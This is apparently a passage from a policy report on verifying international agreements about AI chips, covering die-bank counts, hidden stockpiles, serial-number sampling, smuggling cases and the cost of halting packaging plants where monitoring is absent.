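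A company can show an inspector a die bank, but it can't easily prove that it has no others. Dies are so small that those for 100,000 B300s would fit on a few thousand wafers. The balance helps somewhat, since a missing quantity would appear as MUF, but a hidden stock built up before the first count would never be recorded. Inspectors could reconstruct past production from TSMC's shipping records, although Huawei's orders through an intermediary show that a foundry's records can name the wrong customer.

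Inspectors also have to make sure that what they see is genuine. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends checking the serial numbers of a random sample of chips, and notes that inspectors can confirm a stock only if they have a record of what should be there. As an example of how inspections can be faked, it cites the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, who were accused of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Serial numbers should therefore come from the packaging plant, not the owner of the chips.

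The cost objection applies most strongly to the rule that production must stop wherever monitoring isn't in place. Nvidia's data-center revenue in the quarter to October 2026 averaged more than $8 billion a week, so a delay of a few weeks in certifying one packaging plant could cost more than decades of inspections. Chip companies would say that the rule lets inspectors or a rival government halt an industry. Supporters reply that only a few sites matter for AI chip production. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that only two or three plants probably run the 5-nanometer process on which TSMC makes most AI chips, and expects little disruption to phone chips and other products. Scher and colleagues also propose introducing the agreement in stages, so that inspectors could set up monitoring at each plant before the halt rule applied to it.

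*If Anyone Builds It* suggests banning the production of new AI chips if monitoring proves impossible. The world would lose the benefits of using those chips for permitted purposes, and inspectors would still have to visit fabs to check that none were making AI chips. The ban would make the stocks more important, because dies and memory made before it would become the only source of new accelerators.

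Koopmanschap and Barten consider production tracking technically sufficient today, partly because governments could halt production in the worst case, but they did not assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also think that following chips through the supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centers, but they list supply-chain tracking among the measures that governments would have to develop early. A company can start recording its dies and memory stacks by stage at any time, but nobody can count a die bank after its dies have been packaged.
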